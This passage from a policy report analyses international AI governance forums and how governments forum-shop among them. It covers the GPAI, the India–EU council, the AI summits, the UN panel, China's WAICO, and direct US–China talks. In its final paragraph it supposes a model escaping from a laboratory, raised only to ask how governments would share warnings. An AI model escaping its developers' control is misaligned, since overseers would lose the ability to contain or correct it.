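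Keeping the kingdom out would not have made its AI safer. It has the money to build large systems with or without the GPAI, and it could look for partners in China's new AI organisation instead. Inside the GPAI, its officials at least work on common definitions and hear how others handle risks.

But Helsinki mattered because people cited it in specific complaints. GPAI members have not done this in public, and the Saudis best placed to do it at home could go to prison for it. The clause on free expression is also weaker than it looks, because it protects the rights found in "applicable international law". Saudi Arabia has not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, and could argue that it has fewer obligations than other members. So far, membership has given the kingdom a credential it can advertise but has done very little for its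 critics.

This is still the most persuasive defence of the GPAI as it is now, if members start to use the language. One government could begin by asking in the Plenary how each member's police test facial recognition for errors. Asking everyone would make it harder for any single member to take offence.

### Values as the label of a bloc

Some of the talk about democracy is really about whom to trust with technology, and there is a reasonable argument for linking the two. Countries that buy chips, cloud services and AI models from each other can't inspect everything they buy. It is safer to buy from a country where courts and reporters can expose a hidden weakness, even if that country's democracy has serious faults. Shared values are therefore a rough guide to lower risk, and rivalry with China gives governments a reason to use that guide. The United States might never have joined the GPAI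 without that rivalry.

The label fits the India–EU council better than it fits the GPAI. India's Ministry of External Affairs describes the council as a platform for trade, "trusted technology" and security. After the July 2026 meeting, Jaishankar opened his remarks by warning about dependence on too few sources of production, and Virkkunen, in joint remarks with colleagues, spoke of the EU's "tech sovereignty". India and the EU can both want to depend less on China without agreeing about press freedom.

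The label "democracy" risks excusing the members' own conduct. If it means a partner against China, India and the EU each have a reason to overlook the other's surveillance, because criticism would weaken the partnership. The bloc is also loose. Narendra Modi joined Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit in 2025, and Saudi Arabia is neither a democracy nor an obvious ally against Beijing. "Trusted suppliers" would more accurately describe what India and the EU are building, and it would leave them freer to argue about how each other's police use AI.

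## Why do governments take AI to other forums?

Governments take AI to another forum when it has members, money or technical staff that the GPAI and the India–EU council lack, or when they expect less resistance there. China isn't in the GPAI, and in July 2026 it founded an AI organisation with 28 other countries. Brazil and Serbia joined it and remained GPAI members. The United States has also stayed in the GPAI, although it voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI and now discusses AI directly with China.

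### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing the venue most likely to produce the result a government wants. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) lists four forms: moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, and working in several and making them compete.

Intellectual property is the classic example of governments moving an issue to another forum. In the 1980s the United States and its allies were unhappy with the UN agency responsible for patents and copyright, so they took the subject into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stronger protection. The 2020 paper finds that the United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind. A powerful member's departure weakens the forum and gives other governments reason to follow. Weaker states can also move issues between forums, usually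 to challenge arrangements they had little part in making.

A government that dislikes one AI forum can usually find another that covers the same subject. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that deal with the same subject with none in charge. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that AI fits this description, and predicted that governments would forum-shop and legal rules would conflict. A later study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than 100 institutions that work on AI. It found that they were concentrated in Europe and differed little in function, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026).

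### Summits, the UN and the safety institutes

The AI summits get the attention of national leaders and company bosses. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The signatories included the United States, China and India, which have never all been members of the GPAI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define which risks would be severe enough for them to hold back a model. Neither the GPAI nor the India–EU council has obtained such specific commitments from developers.

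Later hosts of the AI summits changed the focus. France put more emphasis on investment in February 2025, and India chose AI's "impact" as the theme of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so whether a promise made at one is followed up depends on the next host's interest.

The UN offers a seat to every country. In August 2025 its General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in resolution 79/325, cited here in its Russian text, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. It is close to what Canada and France had in mind in 2018, before the GPAI took a different form. The dialogue is a regular meeting where governments that belong to no AI group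 can speak.

The UN can also act without unanimity. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, over the objection of the United States. In the GPAI, that objection alone would have stopped the appointments.

Governments work through their AI safety institutes because the institutes have technical staff. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and all except Kenya also belong to the GPAI. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on a model from Meta and learned that small differences in method could affect the results. Officials who only exchange policy papers would be unlikely to discover this. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

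### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. No country publicly committed to joining for almost a year. Then 29 countries, including Russia, Cuba, Brazil, Serbia and ten from Africa, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

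China has presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the country's foreign ministry described the original proposal as a way to "bridge the AI divide". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. The UN's leadership evidently doesn't want to treat it as a rival.

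Xinhua's headline omits the GPAI, which is also global and intergovernmental, and six years older. But WAICO will have its own legal personality, according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026), so it could employ staff and sign contracts in its own name, while the GPAI relies on the OECD for both.

WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation, not a code for AI developers. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary mentions no duty to test models or report incidents. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists more practical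 functions, such as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

WAICO is still mostly a plan. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so, and by then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a report on a foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The ministry's spokesman said China would keep working to get the organisation running. Nobody has yet shown who will pay for it or how members will vote.

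### An open door and a development agenda

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how WAICO differs from its competitors. In June 2026, before the signing, they scored 15 institutions and documents on how much each emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

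They also rated breadth of membership from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to all, and gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Forum | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Features, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
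| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Safety institutes' network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |

By this measure, WAICO would be the only established organisation that is open to any state, sets no test of values and focuses on development. Guey and colleagues call this competitive regime creation, a term the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane use for when dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one.

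The formula exaggerates the contrast. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards China's side. It also treats safety as the opposite of development, although a clinic in Tanzania needs an AI system that is both affordable and safe. The scores come from founding texts, so the GPAI counts as a club with shared values based on what its founders wrote in 2020, even though it has since admitted Saudi Arabia.

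Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political condition on members, and overlap little with the GPAI. The known signatories fit the first prediction, and China's summary of the agreement is consistent with the second. The third also looks right so far. Official accounts name only some of the original 29 signatories, but eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, and none of these belongs to the GPAI (Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)). Going by the published names and AsiaOne's regional totals, at most nine of the 38 founding members could be in the GPAI, and the number may be much lower.

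The two organisations still want to help some of the same governments. Indonesia and Laos were among WAICO's first signatories, and Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Singapore is the GPAI's only member in Southeast Asia, but the OECD has been courting the region with Japanese and British support. Officials at its Bangkok workshops in 2025 and 2026 wanted to know how to set priorities and coordinate their ministries, according to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*. Vietnam's government could take policy advice from the OECD and help with software from China, which would give both a reason to improve what they offer.

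### What Brazil and Serbia gain from both

Brazil has a say over written guidance in the GPAI and may gain technology through WAICO. In the GPAI, it can block any report and nominate experts. In August 2024, its technology minister, Luciana Santos, planned to increase Brazil's participation by having the national scientific computing laboratory act as the country's AI institute in the partnership, according to O Mundo Diplomático (2024). The government expects WAICO to provide a platform that matches members who need AI with members who can supply it, along with training and joint work on open-source projects, TeleSíntese reports. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research.

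Joining WAICO also fits what Brazil had been asking for. At the Paris summit in February 2025, its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, wanted institutions such as the UN to help govern AI and called for "adequate representation of developing countries", according to O Mundo Diplomático (translated from Portuguese). Vieira also warned that uncontrolled AI in the hands of a few could have serious consequences for democracies. WAICO gives developing countries more seats, though China, as founder and host, will probably have the most influence.

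Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership a hedge in the split between the United States and China. Membership is useful even before WAICO does anything, because a country with two possible partners can bargain with each. The practical benefits have been promised but not yet delivered, and Brazil may still need to ratify the agreement under its domestic procedures.

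Serbia has taken a larger role in the GPAI than most countries of its size, hosting the ministers in 2024 and serving as co-chair in 2025. Its reasons for joining WAICO are less clear. *Нова моћна организација ступа на сцену* (Ристић, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the commentator Milena Šović compared AI to oil and nuclear technology and welcomed Serbia's early involvement. This is her opinion, not a government explanation. Joining does fit Serbia's wider foreign policy, since the country is a candidate for EU membership and has a free trade agreement with China.

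Neither country has to choose between the two bodies, because their requirements are compatible. The GPAI requires members to accept the OECD AI Principles, and nothing in China's summary of the WAICO agreement conflicts with them. The countries could face a choice if WAICO wrote technical standards that differed from those its members' other partners use.

### India's choices

India has used each venue for a different purpose. The GPAI, which it chaired during the merger, gave it an equal vote with the OECD countries. The council with the EU has helped it get joint research and closer technical ties. The New Delhi summit let it choose the theme, invite the guests and present itself as a voice for poorer countries.

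It has also made the venues support one another. The GPAI's ministers met alongside the summit, so officials could attend both. The ministers also wanted to link the OECD's catalogue of tools to a project from the summit.

India accepts very different texts on AI. As a member of BRICS, a group that also includes China, Russia and Brazil, it joined a leaders' statement on AI in July 2025 that Guey and colleagues score at +2.0, the same as WAICO. They score the GPAI at −1.0. India can accept both partly because neither binds it. AsiaOne, the RCC and China's foreign ministry do not name India among WAICO's signatories. India has reason to be cautious about joining, since it competes with China to lead the countries WAICO hopes to serve.

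This activity abroad has left little trace at home, where India's AI guidelines mention neither the GPAI nor the India–EU council.

### US policy on multilateral AI bodies

The United States rejects international control of AI but still takes part in bodies that can't impose it. In February 2025, it and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan listed international bodies, including the UN and the OECD, and said too many of them had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The plan called for American diplomats to use their positions in these bodies to argue for innovation and against Chinese influence, and did not propose leaving them.

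Michael Kratsios, who had negotiated the limits on the GPAI's role in 2020, returned to the White House as its science adviser in 2025. That September he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. Five months later, the United States voted against the UN panel.

The GPAI has escaped this hostility. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, on which the original GPAI proposal was modelled. The GPAI was not on the list, and the OECD still names the United States as a member. The GPAI makes no rules, so staying has few drawbacks, and the US veto over every report prevents others from using the GPAI's name for something the United States dislikes. The same reasoning may explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi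 summit's non-binding declaration.

The United States has preferred to deal with China directly on the most sensitive subjects. In September 2026 it announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

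These talks are the only forum where the governments of the two countries whose companies build the most capable models speak directly to each other. But an unwritten agreement is even harder to check than a joint statement, and other countries have no part in it.

### Do many forums dilute the effort?

Critics of having so many forums can point to how few officials understand AI. A ministry with three specialists can't prepare properly for a GPAI Plenary, a UN dialogue, a summit and a WAICO meeting in the same year. Even within the GPAI, most member governments sent no comments on its paper about agentic AI. More meetings would spread these officials more thinly, and the finding that AI institutions are only weakly differentiated suggests that much of the work overlaps.

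Governments can also avoid commitments by choosing among forums. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* warns that forum shopping can delay or weaken regulation and leave agreements that nobody carries out. A country under pressure over police surveillance, for example, could neglect the GPAI's discussions and point to its own work on AI training in Shanghai as proof that it takes governance seriously.

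One argument for having many forums is that either the United States or China could block a single forum that included both and worked by consensus. Smaller groups have been able to act. The UN majority appointed its panel, and three safety institutes tested a model together without waiting for other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers also doubt governments will agree on a treaty soon and prefer to strengthen the existing mix of forums. It cites Klein and Patrick, who envision different states joining different initiatives, with non-binding agreements leading to stronger ones.

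This argument is persuasive for training, shared data and methods of testing. A workshop for officials in Bangkok is no less useful if China holds another in Shanghai, and countries that get different advice can compare it. Duplication does more damage to technical standards and formats for incident reports, which are useful because everyone uses the same ones. If WAICO and the GPAI adopted different formats, Brazil might have to fill in both.

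Neither a coalition nor a tidier set of institutions would solve the problem of the most dangerous models. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the term "regime complex" fits commercial AI well but not strategic competition, where American export controls on chips and China's drive for self-sufficiency are opposing policies rather than overlapping rules. A coalition without the United States or China would not reach many of the leading developers. For the most dangerous models, talks between the United States and China matter more than the number of other forums.

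Other countries would still need to hear what those two governments learn. If one of them used the new channel to warn the other about a model that had escaped from a laboratory, the announced arrangement would not require either to tell Australia or Brazil. GPAI members could pass on such a warning through national contact points, but China would not be one of those members, and Brazil and Serbia would be among the few governments in both GPAI's camp and China's.
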